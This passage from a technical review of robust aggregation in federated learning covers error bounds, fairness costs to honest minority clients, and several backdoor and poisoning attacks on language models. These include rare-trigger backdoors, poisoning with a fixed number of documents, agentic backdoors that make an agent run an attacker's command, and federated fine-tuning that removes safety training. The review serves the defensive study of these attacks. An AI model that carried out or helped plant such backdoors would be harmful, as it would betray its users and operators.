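The error therefore scales as $\sqrt\alpha\,\zeta$, whereas in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem it scales as $\alpha R$. With 1% of clients bad, these quantities are $0.1\zeta$ and $0.01R$. The scaling differs because $R$ is a maximum and $\zeta$ is an average, so a few honest clients can lie much farther away than $\zeta$. If 1% of honest clients lie $10\zeta$ away and the rest agree, the average squared distance is still about $\zeta^2$, and dropping that 1% moves the mean by $0.1\zeta$.

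Karimireddy and colleagues also give a method that matches the bound. Write $s$ now for the size of the sampling noise in one client's whole update. Without constants, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\alpha\,\zeta^2 + s\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha + 1/m}{T}} + \frac1T .$$

The noise term shrinks as training continues while the heterogeneity term remains, but the proof assumes that each client computes every gradient on fresh, independent examples. A clinic that trains on the same 20 records in every round repeats the same sampling error each time, so that error belongs in the heterogeneity term, $\zeta$. A small fixed dataset can therefore raise the permanent error even when all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

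The lower bound can be avoided if honest clients' disagreement shrinks along with their average gradient, so that each honest client's own gradient is zero at the optimum. One model then fits all their data, and any remaining disagreement stands out more as training proceeds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error then goes to zero if $\alpha$ is small enough. They say that disagreement typically shrinks in this way for models with many more parameters than needed.

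A single model can plausibly fit every honest client's data when the task is labeling photographs, which most people would label alike. This is less plausible when the task is predicting the next word on a keyboard. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, "my name is" has a different correct continuation for nearly every user, so a model could fit them all only if the preceding text revealed who was typing.

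Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, cover the ground between a fixed limit on disagreement and disagreement that disappears. They assume that

$$\text{average squared disagreement} \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\text{honest average gradient}\|^2 .$$

$G$ is the disagreement that remains at the honest optimum, and $B$ measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. A fixed limit alone cannot bound the disagreement, even for simple regression. In one example, one client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always zero, so the average squared disagreement is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ does.

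They prove that no method can guarantee any finite error unless

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

This is the breakdown point. With $B = 0$ it is the familiar one half. With $B^2 = 2$ it is a quarter, and with $B^2 = 8$ a tenth. Below it, the unavoidable excess loss for strongly convex problems is proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-(2+B^2)\,\alpha}\;G^2 ,$$

so $B$ does damage even before the breakdown point. With 10% of clients bad, the fraction in front of $G^2$ is 0.125 for $B = 0$, 0.17 for $B^2 = 2$ and 1 for $B^2 = 7$.

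The proof that a minority well short of half is enough uses three groups of clients. The losses of one group of $b$ clients strongly favor one setting of the parameters, those of another group of $b$ strongly favor a distant one, and everyone else's are nearly flat. Either of the first two groups could be the bad one, and the server can't tell which, because the two are the same size and the other clients have almost no effect on where the optimum lies. The flatter the majority's losses, the farther apart the two favored settings can be. In a keyboard model, most clients have nearly flat losses for any phrase that few people type.

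Allouah and colleagues also tested when training breaks down in practice. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 10 honest clients, each holding images of a different digit, and one to nine bad clients that reversed the sign of their updates. All four robust rules they tried failed once more than a quarter of the clients were bad. The honest clients differed about as much as the task allows, so the experiment doesn't locate the threshold for ordinary clients. The same approach did better in a small linear regression, where training succeeded with seven honest clients holding one data point each and three bad ones, although theory that assumes a fixed limit on disagreement couldn't explain why. These results don't give a safe percentage of bad clients for a language model, since that would require knowing the model's $B$. Allouah and colleagues could only approximate $G$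 and $B$ even for their digit classifier.

### What robust rules cost honest minorities

A server that discounts outlying updates will discount some from honest clients too, whether or not anyone attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues give an extreme example, in which just over half the clients hold −1 and the rest hold +1. The true mean is about 0, but the median is −1.

They measured the effect in two experiments on handwritten digits. The first had 20 honest clients, and some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, 5 of 25 clients were bad, and all 5 copied the updates of one honest client. This attack is based on the second reading of the 90–10 example. Every bad update is identical to an honest one, so no filter can single it out.

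| Aggregation rule | No bad clients, similar data | No bad clients, different data | Copying attack, similar data | Copying attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum (picks the one update closest to its neighbours) | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
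| Centred clipping (shortens updates far from a reference point, then averages) | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

When clients had similar data, all the rules did reasonably well. When they had different data, three of the four robust rules lost 8 to 17 points without any attack. The accuracies even flatter them. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, these models had learned only the two or three commonest digits and ignored the rest, so the test images must have been dominated by those digits as well. Someone who only ever wrote the rare digits would have had a useless model with an advertised accuracy of 80%. (Averaging updates in small random groups before applying the rule recovers much of the loss, as a later section explains.)

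Karimireddy and colleagues note that honest clients can suffer in the same way even when their data comes from the same source, if each gradient is computed on a single example. Larger batches fix that problem, but they don't help when each client holds different digits.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, ran a similar audit on real divisions of medical data among four to six hospitals or regions, using small linear models. The robust rules mostly discounted the participant with the most distant updates, which wasn't always the smallest. Among four hospitals with heart-disease records, they discounted a Swiss one with 30 patients. Among six centres with skin images, the median halved the influence of the largest, which held 53% of the data, and balanced accuracy, which counts every diagnosis equally, fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. The smallest centre gained from such rules.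 Under the geometric median, accuracy on its own images rose from 76.6% to 91.3%.

Discounting an outlier doesn't always reduce accuracy. On the heart data, the median roughly halved the Swiss hospital's influence, yet accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. But when Malkani weighted hospitals by patient count, the median ignored the Swiss hospital entirely, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under a weighted mean.

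The clearest harm came from an attacker whose updates stayed within the range of honest ones. On the heart data, this attack had little effect on the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but it lowered that hospital's score by 9.5 points under the median, the rule meant to protect it.

Centred clipping reduced performance very little in both papers when there were no attackers, but a rule that keeps honest outliers also tends to keep harmful ones. On Malkani's cancer-survival data, clipping lost 0.1 points without an attack and the median lost 2.8. When the largest region attacked, clipping lost a further 8.7 points and the median a further 3.6.

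None of these experiments involves dialect speakers or any other linguistic minority, but the same mechanism should apply to them. If 2% of phones hold text in Scots, the median value of a parameter that matters only for Scots will be close to whatever the other 98% send. The number of correct suggestions a Scots speaker would lose as a result is unknown, and it can't be measured from experiments on digits and hospital records. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports work by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust methods filtered out honest clients with statistically rare data, with minority groups particularly affected.

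Using clients' losses instead of their updates has the same problem. *FedPCA* (2025) compares clients with rare data to clients with wrong labels and finds that the model has a high loss on both. Methods designed for fairness give both kinds of client more weight, which amplifies the wrong labels, while methods designed for robustness give both less weight, which suppresses the rare data.

### Giving each client its own model

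All of this assumes that every client must end up with the same model. Personalised federated learning drops that assumption. If a Scots speaker's phone can keep a Scots model, the server no longer has to decide whether to include Scots updates in the average.

In *Ditto* (2020), an influential version, clients train a shared model in the usual way, and each also trains a private model on its own data, with a penalty for differing from the shared one. The server can use any robust rule for the shared model, and in *Ditto*'s tests adding such rules could further improve the private models. A strict rule also does less harm here, because a client whose updates the server ignores can still learn from its own data.

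But how far should a client trust the shared model? Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, work this out for the estimation of a mean. Each client combines its own average, with weight $1-\lambda$, and a robust average of everybody's, with weight $\lambda$. With many clients, the value of $\lambda$ that minimises their bound on the client's error is

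$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{V/n}{(1+\kappa)\,V/n + h_i^2 + \kappa\,h^2} ,$$

where $V$ is the variance of a single example, $h_i$ is the distance between client $i$'s true mean and the honest average, and $h^2$ is the average of $h_i^2$ over honest clients. The factor $\kappa$ measures how badly bad clients can mislead the aggregation rule, and is at best $b/(m-2b)$.

A client benefits more from relying on the others when its sampling noise, $V/n$, is larger, and less when heterogeneity is larger. Allouah and colleagues' simulations used 600 clients, 100 of them bad, with $V = 225$, $h^2 = 4$ and 20 examples each. With these values, the formula gives $\lambda^* = 0.59$ for a typical client. $\lambda^*$ would be 0.79 with a single example and 0.02 with 2,000, when the client would do best almost alone.

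Personalisation gives the least protection from bad clients to those with the least data, because they have to rely more on others. The part of the squared error that bad clients cause is proportional to $\lambda^2$. Compared with full reliance on the shared average, personalisation removes nearly all of this error for the client with 2,000 examples, about two thirds for the client with 20, and only 38% for the client with one.

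Personalisation can still help in intermediate cases. When 150 of the 600 simulated clients were bad, the right mixture halved the error compared with working alone. Allouah and colleagues also trained image classifiers with 20 clients. When data were scarce and three or six clients were bad, an intermediate $\lambda$ beat both working alone and full collaboration. With nine bad clients, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy. Their algorithm has every client run its own federated training with all the others, which may suit 20 hospitals but is unlikely to suit a million phones. They present it more as a tool for analysis than as a practical system.

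More recent work tries to reduce the communication this combination needs or to divide the model more sensibly. *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) combines personalised training with compression of updates to single bits, and reports accuracy close to federated averaging on small image datasets when no client is bad. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) analyses clients that share one part of a model and keep another part private. The private part absorbs the differences between clients, and robust aggregation protects the shared part. In a keyboard, the shared part might summarise the preceding words, while a private last layer chose the next word. A phone would then have to learn only that layer from its 400 sentences, but most words in a 10,000-word vocabulary would never appear in them.

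## Rare words and topics that few clients cover

If a word never appears in a phone's 400 sentences, that phone's update contains almost no information about it. When nearly every phone lacks the word, what the model learns about it depends on the few that have it. Bad clients may be a tiny share of the network and still make up most of those few.

### A majority on one phrase

Suppose 100,000 clients train a keyboard model, 100 of them are bad, and only 50 honest clients type the name of a village bakery. The bad clients all write that the bakery has closed. They make up 0.1% of all clients but 67% of those who mention the bakery.

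More generally, if a fraction $q$ of honest clients use a phrase, the bad clients outnumber them whenever

$$q < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} .$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.1%, that covers every phrase used by fewer than about one client in 1,000. A single update can carry text about hundreds of these phrases, so the attackers don't have to choose just one.

The damage depends on which clients the server counts when it combines their updates. Suppose a parameter matters only for the name of one bakery. The 50 honest clients who use the name send +1, 100 bad clients send −1, and all other clients send 0.

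| Aggregation rule | Without the bad clients | With the bad clients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all clients | +0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| Mean over clients that mention the bakery | +1 | −0.33 |
| Median over all clients | 0 | 0 |
| Median over clients that mention the bakery | +1 | −1 |

Averaging over all clients shrinks the attackers' contribution to a rare word's update, but it shrinks the honest clients' contribution by the same factor, so the average still has the wrong sign if the attackers' contribution is larger. Some servers also use an adaptive optimiser, which could undo much of the shrinkage because it takes larger steps for parameters whose updates are usually small.

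Averaging only over the clients that mention the bakery lets the model learn rare names quickly, but it also lets the attackers control what the model learns about the bakery's name. If they send −10 instead of −1, the mean falls to −6.3. A median usually limits the effect of exaggerated values, but the attackers send most of these 150 updates, so the median is their value.

The median over all clients blocks the attack completely. It also blocks the bakery, and would do so even without attackers, because any value that fewer than half the clients send looks like an outlier. A trimmed mean that dropped the top and bottom 1% would also block both here, since it would drop all 150 nonzero values.

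Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. A round of 500 phones from this network would include an average of 0.25 honest clients who mention the bakery and 0.5 bad clients. About 31% of rounds would include at least one bad client but no honest client who mentions the bakery. Only 13% would include at least one such honest client and no bad ones.

### Embeddings and shared layers

The example assumes a parameter that matters for only one name. Language models have similar parameters in the input embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Training on a sentence changes only the rows for the words in it. A phone with 1,600 words of text can therefore change at most 1,600 of 10,000 rows, and in practice far fewer, because people repeat words. At about 100 numbers per row, such a table would take up about a million of the early Gboard model's 1.4 million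 parameters.

The output layer is a mixed case. For every prediction it scores the whole vocabulary, and training raises the score of the word that came next and lowers all the others a little. Every client therefore sends something for every word. For the bakery's name, 99,850 clients send a faint push downwards and 50 send a strong push upwards. The mean can balance the two, but the median sees only the faint push, so a server that used it would slowly teach the model never to suggest the name. (Many models use one table for both input and output, which mixes the two effects.)

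All text passes through the layers between the embedding and output layers, so every client changes all the weights in those layers. None of these weights is specific to the bakery, so the model learns about it through slight adjustments to weights that every other client is also adjusting. A hundred bad clients in 100,000 can hardly move the median update to such a weight, but neither can the 50 honest clients who write about the bakery.

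Large language models depend more on these shared layers. They split unusual names into common fragments, and many clients' text updates the rows for those fragments. Only the combination is rare, and the shared layers have to learn it. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, usually doesn't change the embedding table. Counting how many clients use each word is therefore more informative for a small keyboard model than for a large model that clients fine-tune together.

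### Items that no honest voter has scored

*Robust Sparse Voting*, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite for their claim about sparsity, is about this kind of thin coverage, not noisy gradients. Allouah and colleagues look for a voting rule that limits the influence of malicious voters even when few or no honest people have scored an alternative. The median fails when the only score is dishonest, and adding a few honest votes doesn't fully fix the problem. If five honest voters give a video 0 and another five give it 100, an eleventh voter can put the median anywhere from 0 to 100.

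Guarantees for the median normally assume an honest majority, which some alternatives don't have. Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for something else, which they call Lipschitz resilience. Removing any one voter $v$ may change the result for any alternative $a$ by at most a fixed amount $L$:

$$\left|\,\text{result}_a(\text{all voters}) - \text{result}_a(\text{all voters except } v)\,\right| \le L .$$

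Each voter must be able to move a result by at most $L$, whatever scores the voters give. $F$ malicious voters can therefore move it by at most $F \cdot L$, even if no honest person has voted on that alternative. The mean and the median don't meet this condition, because no fixed $L$ limits a single voter's influence on either.

The limit also applies to honest clients. With $L$ = 0.01, the 50 honest clients in the bakery example could move the result by at most 0.5, and the 100 bad ones by at most 1. The bad clients can still outweigh the honest ones, but the maximum damage they can do is known in advance.

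Allouah and colleagues built a voting algorithm, Mehestan, that meets this condition. It first puts everyone's scores on a common scale, by comparing voters who scored the same alternatives, and then combines them with a version of the median that is pulled towards zero. If all voters agree apart from their personal scales, and every two voters have enough alternatives in common to compare those scales, Mehestan recovers the shared preferences once each alternative has more than

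$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^{2}$$

votes. For four alternatives with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and $L$ = 0.1, that is 1,280 votes for each alternative. An alternative that few people have scored will not get them. For rare items the theory therefore limits the harm but doesn't promise a correct answer.

The experiments with Mehestan used simulated data, with 150 voters and 300 alternatives. In the test with malicious voters, each honest voter scored about 8% of the alternatives, while each malicious voter scored all of them. Fifteen malicious voters would thus have supplied about as many scores for a typical alternative as all the honest voters together. Mehestan tolerated malicious voters better with $L$ = 0.1 than with no limit on influence. Without a limit, it did poorly because the malicious voters could distort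 the common scale.

Without malicious voters, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. But when scores were sparsest, Mehestan did worse than rescaling each voter's scores and taking medians, probably because too few voters had scored the same alternatives.

The simulated attack was mild. The malicious voters all sent the same random scores, and Allouah and colleagues measured how well the results for all 300 alternatives correlated with the true scores. They did not report what happens when malicious voters target a single alternative because no honest voter has scored it, the danger that motivated the paper.

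### Recommender systems

Federated recommendation is closer to language modelling because its clients do train a model. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that store an embedding for each film or game. A client sends meaningful updates only for the items it has interacted with, much as a phone updates only the embeddings of words it has seen.

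They point out that if a robust rule were applied to all clients, most of its inputs would be zeros, as in the bakery example. They therefore apply each rule item by item, counting only the clients that reported on that item. The number of bad clients a rule can tolerate then depends on the item. The median can in principle tolerate any minority of bad clients, but a handful of accounts may be the majority of those reporting on an obscure game.

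One dataset, from the games platform Steam, has 3,753 users, 5,134 games and about 115,000 interactions, an average of 22 per game. An attacker who controls 5% of clients has 197 accounts. Since 97% of the games each had fewer than 200 users, those accounts could outnumber the honest users of nearly every game.

In the main experiment, 3% of clients were malicious, and the server took a plain mean of the clients' updates. Before the attack, the model ranked the game a user actually chose next in the top 10 of about 100 candidates 69% of the time. Under four versions of the attack, this fell to between 3% and 13%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Across three datasets and several measures, performance dropped by 47% to 98%.

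Two of the four versions of the attack required no knowledge of honest clients' updates, because the bad clients all sent the same random noise. Two versions gave each bad client no more items than the most active honest users had, so that an unusually long list wouldn't reveal the attacker. Attackers who only falsified their training data did much less harm on Steam, leaving the hit rate at 64%.

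Zhang and colleagues also attacked a more complex recommender that contains a shared neural network, with 10% of clients bad. The attack did more harm under the median than under the mean. They suggest this is because, where bad clients are the majority, the median is their value, while the mean still includes some honest updates, as in the bakery table. The bad clients attacked both the shared network and the embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage came from each.

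All of these attacks tried to degrade the recommender as a whole. An attacker targeting a single obscure game would presumably need far fewer accounts.

### Triggers that meet no opposition

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in federated models by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely have. These edge-case backdoors, as they called them, targeted inputs that look easy but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. In one case, the model learned to classify photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The backdoors worked for image classification, text prediction and sentiment analysis. The researchers also proved that finding a backdoor in a finished model is computationally hard in general.

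In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, Yoo and Kwak (2022) planted backdoors in text classifiers by poisoning the embeddings of rare words. Fewer than 1% of clients were enough to control the output when the trigger appeared, and 0.1% were enough on an easier dataset, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary sentences.

A toy model helps explain why rare inputs are such good targets. Let $P$ be the probability that a keyboard suggests "has closed" after the bakery's name, and suppose that a single number in the model controls $P$ and affects nothing else. The training text contains the name $H$ times in honest sentences, none of which says the bakery has closed, and $B$ times in bad sentences, all of which do. With the usual training loss, the net push on that number is proportional to

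$$B\,(1-P) - H\,P .$$

The push is zero when $P = B/(B+H)$. If the 100 bad and 50 honest clients all use the name equally often, training settles at $P$ = 67%. If no honest client uses the name, $H$ = 0 and the push is always upwards, so $P$ approaches 100% however small $B$ is, though more slowly when $B$ is small.

Text about other subjects doesn't appear in the expression, so a million messages about football don't change what the model predicts after the bakery's name. If the trigger is a made-up word, or anything else that no honest text contains, honest clients' updates don't counteract it.

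In a real model, phrases share weights, so training on messages about football can disturb what the model has learned about a bakery. A backdoor involving the bakery may therefore fade even if no honest data contradict it.

### Evidence from centrally trained models

The toy model implies that an attacker needs a certain number of bad examples rather than a certain share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this, using ordinary central training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

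The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 weren't enough. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text for models of a fixed size. This matters because larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference for the two smallest models. Increasing it from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

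Their other experiments show the toy model's limits. In a test with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, even though that text didn't contain the trigger. The backdoors they planted in pretraining also didn't survive the kind of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, however, reports that with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after such training.

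*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, complicates the argument about unopposed triggers. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

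One experiment compared two triggers, a string of unusual punctuation and any file path containing the word "anthropic". The largest model produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the file path, but only 10.5% of prompts with the string. If only a lack of opposing training data mattered, the string should have worked at least as well, because it doesn't occur in ordinary text.

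The two triggers weren't tested in quite the same way. The file path was part of the user's request, whereas the string appeared beside an unrelated task, so the agent had an ordinary command to give instead. Honest documents may also have done little to counteract the file path trigger. They weaken a backdoor when they show its trigger followed by something else, which can be rare even for a fairly ordinary trigger. "Anthropic" is a real word, but honest documents would hardly ever show a path containing it followed by a different command. The file path may also be easier to learn, because the model has already learned what a file path is. The backdoor worked just as well on paths that weren't in the poisoned documents.

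The number of documents an attacker needs also depends on the behaviour, so the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed is not a general threshold. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the strange string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, a much weaker effect than Souly and colleagues got with far fewer. Hu and colleagues' backdoor had to survive several stages of clean training and produce a specific command, whereas Souly and colleagues' backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to teach.

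### From documents to clients

None of these experiments with centralized training measured how many bad clients it would take to poison a model in federated training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. If each token is counted as a word, that is about as much text as 260 phones held in Gboard's early training, at roughly 1,600 words per phone. A single client could store all 250 documents, but their combined effect would reach the server as one update in one round.

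Part of the result may still carry over. If each phone takes part once, in a round of 500, and the server takes a plain mean, each bad phone contributes 1/500 of its update, so 100 of them contribute a fifth of one phone's update in total. That total is the same whether the network has 100,000 phones and trains for 200 rounds or has 1.5 million and trains for 3,000. More honest phones mean more rounds, but if none of those phones has text containing the trigger, nothing in the extra rounds directly counteracts the attack. Larger rounds would weaken the attack, and so would the accidental fading that Souly and colleagues observed.

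The timing of the bad updates may matter too. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples were less effective when many shared a batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples. If the same is true of federated rounds, 100 bad phones spread over 100 rounds would do more harm than 100 in a single round.

A federated server receives each client's contribution as a unit, so it can limit how far any one client moves the model, provided that secure aggregation doesn't prevent the check. Web pages rarely come with reliable information about who wrote them, so a developer who collects text from the web usually can't tell whether 250 documents came from 250 people or from one, and can't limit each author's influence in the same way.

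If clients in federated learning compute the updates, a malicious client can enlarge its update to offset the averaging. An attacker who publishes poisoned web pages can't do this, because the developer calculates the gradients.

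## Experiments on federated language models

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) measured how much more effective a malicious client's attack is when it alters its update instead of only falsifying its data. Their model was similar to those that phone keyboards use to predict the next word.

### Next-word prediction with Reddit users

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" treated each Reddit user as a client and trained a recurrent network with 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 words to predict the next word in a post. The 83,293 clients had an average of 247 posts each, and 100 of them took part in each round. The attackers wanted the model to finish a sentence they had chosen with a word they had chosen, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

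Under plain averaging, a single malicious client with altered software planted the backdoor in one round. The model then finished the sentence as the attacker wanted almost every time, and its accuracy on other text didn't change. A single client that used only false data failed to plant the backdoor.

In a second experiment, bad clients took part only when the server picked them. When 0.01% of clients (about 8) were bad and sent altered updates, the backdoor worked 50% of the time, averaged over 100 rounds. Attackers who could only falsify their data needed 2.5% of clients, or about 2,100, for a similar result. (The paper's introduction gives 400, which would be 0.5%.) At 0.01%, the server picks a bad client about once in 100 rounds, so the 50% is probably an average of runs in which one took part early and runs in which none did.

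The backdoors faded once only honest clients were training. Those triggered by a common phrase, such as "like driving", faded fastest, which fits the argument about rare words. Even the "like driving" backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds, however. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that honest clients' text overwrites the backdoors. Word embeddings made up 94% of the model's parameters, and few honest updates change the embeddings of a rare trigger.

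They also swapped one word of the pasta sentence and compared how large an update each version needed. The update had a length of 53 with "is", which occurs 8.6 million times in the Reddit data, 46 with "looks" (250,000 occurrences), and 27 with "tastes" (11,000). Attackers who choose a rarer trigger can therefore send a smaller update, which is harder to tell from an honest one. This is direct evidence that sparse coverage helps attackers, but it is limited because the comparison uses only one sentence and counts how often a word occurs rather than how many clients use it.

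There is no comparable evidence about small client datasets, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues excluded users with fewer than 150 posts to make sure that each client had enough data. The same rule would have removed most users from McMahan and colleagues' largest test, where users averaged about twenty posts each.

The defences had mixed results. Krum, which picks the one update closest to its neighbours, made the attack easier. In a round of 1,000 clients, honest updates were so scattered that a bad one near the middle looked the most typical, and a tiny fraction of bad clients had a high chance of getting an update chosen. The scatter that helped the attacker came from both real differences between users and sampling noise, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Using the median reduced ordinary accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Norm clipping with added noise still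 let some backdoors through when 5% of the clients in a round were bad, and settings strict enough to stop them made the model much worse at its main task.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, still uses a version of the pasta sentence. Its sentiment test has a quite different trigger, the sentence "I am an african american" at the start of a tweet. Some honest users would write that about themselves. Their text could counteract the backdoor, but if the backdoor survived, the model would misclassify the tweets they start this way.

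### How many clients can an attacker control?

Many attack experiments assume that a large share of clients is bad. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, object that this is unrealistic for phones. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who falsify data and 0.01% for attackers who alter updates, since the latter have to break into the device. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with specialists rather than from counts of compromised phones. (Two of the four authors worked at Google.)

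Their argument is mostly about cost. At around $25 per phone, matching 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million for the hardware alone. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with that many phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

All of this assumes that each client is a real device. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry about fake accounts, which cost far less than real devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer that a company unable to keep out millions of fakes should fix that before it deploys federated learning. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well a service can verify its clients' identities, which will differ between a phone maker and an open website.

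Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran experiments, though none on language. They used handwritten characters, photographs and shopping records, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients and attackers who wanted to lower overall accuracy. Under plain averaging, with bad shares at the practical limits, false data reduced accuracy by 2 points or less. Altered updates reduced it by 4 points on photographs, 9 on shopping records and 10 on handwriting. (Another passage in the paper gives 5 points for false data on handwriting and 2 for altered updates, so the handwriting figures are uncertain.)

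They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust, which seems too generous. They say elsewhere that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a real service, and some of the drops in their own results are larger.

Their measure also overstates how well plain averaging works, because it takes the best accuracy the model reached in any round. As they note, a single altered update can stop a model trained with plain averaging from learning anything more. If 0.01% of clients are bad and the server picks 50 per round, it picks a bad one about once in 200 rounds. By then the model may have learned most of what it will learn, and a later collapse wouldn't affect the score. With 500 clients per round, as in Gboard's largest early rounds, the server would pick a bad one about once in 20 rounds.

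The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Norm clipping scales down any update longer than a set limit. With clipping, accuracy fell by less than one point on all three datasets, even when 1% of clients were bad. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending altered updates, clipping kept the drop in accuracy below 5 points.

But these results concern attacks on overall accuracy, which a backdoor can leave unchanged. In the Reddit experiment, attackers who used false data needed to control 2.5% of clients, 25 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' practical limit for such attacks. Attackers who altered updates needed 0.01%, which is exactly the limit for that kind of attack. A backdoor in a phone keyboard therefore looks realistic if the server takes a plain mean of the updates and the attacker can break into phones, but much less so if the attacker can only supply false data by typing.

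### Fine-tuning large language models

More recent experiments use far larger models and far fewer clients. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA, which left 3.4 million parameters to train in the Llama model. Ten clients held 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, three of the clients did ten training steps each.

Honest clients trained on real conversations with chatbots, while malicious clients trained on harmful material meant to undo the model's safety training. The datasets were built as in Ye and colleagues' *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the final model, trained with plain averaging, answered safely for one of four combinations of honest and harmful data. One set of scores comes from a simple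 pattern matcher and the other from a language model used as a judge.

| Bad clients out of 10 | Llama, pattern matcher | Llama, judge | Qwen, pattern matcher | Qwen, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 75.8% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 20.8% | 77.7% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 14.8% | 60.8% | 44.2% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 7.3% | 55.0% | 39.8% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 7.7% | 39.0% | 24.4% |

Two bad clients caused most of the damage to Llama, at least by the judge's scores. Neither model became less useful on ordinary prompts, so an operator who checked only for quality would have missed the damage. Such damage may not require an attacker, since a company using logs from a chatbot without safety training could send much the same updates in good faith.

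Tao and colleagues tried seven existing defences with three bad clients out of ten. On Llama, these left the pattern matcher's score between 52% and 62%, compared with 52% for plain averaging. On Qwen, the best defence raised it from 61% to 81%. But each round had only three updates, too few for comparing them to reveal much. Bad clients also outnumber honest ones in 18% of rounds, and no defence that relies on an honest majority can work in those. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same defences would perform in rounds of several hundred phones.

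Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, planted backdoors in three models of about 7 billion parameters, again with LoRA and ten clients. All ten clients took part in every round, and up to four were malicious, each with half of its examples poisoned. Most tasks used 1,000 training examples, though it is unclear from the paper whether each client had that many or all ten shared them.

In one task, the attackers wanted the model to answer ordinary questions with insults whenever a trigger appeared. Under plain averaging, LLaMA 2 did so for 44% to 92% of prompts with a trigger, depending on which trigger was used, and for at most 3% of prompts without one. With a trigger, Qwen did so for 18% to 52% of prompts and Mistral for 7% to 38%. When the attackers wanted LLaMA to comply with harmful requests, it did so 43% to 57% of the time with the trigger and 40% to 47% of the time without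 it. The attack therefore made the model less safe in general, as in Tao and colleagues' experiment, rather than only when the trigger appeared.

Averaged over five triggers, the attack's success rate rose from 10% of prompts with one bad client to 16% with two and 38% with three. Results for single triggers were erratic, and one trigger worked for 36% of prompts with two bad clients but only 4% with three. Large updates were less useful to the attacker than in the Reddit experiment. When bad clients doubled the size of their updates, the model broke down and repeated "2024 2024", which anybody would notice.

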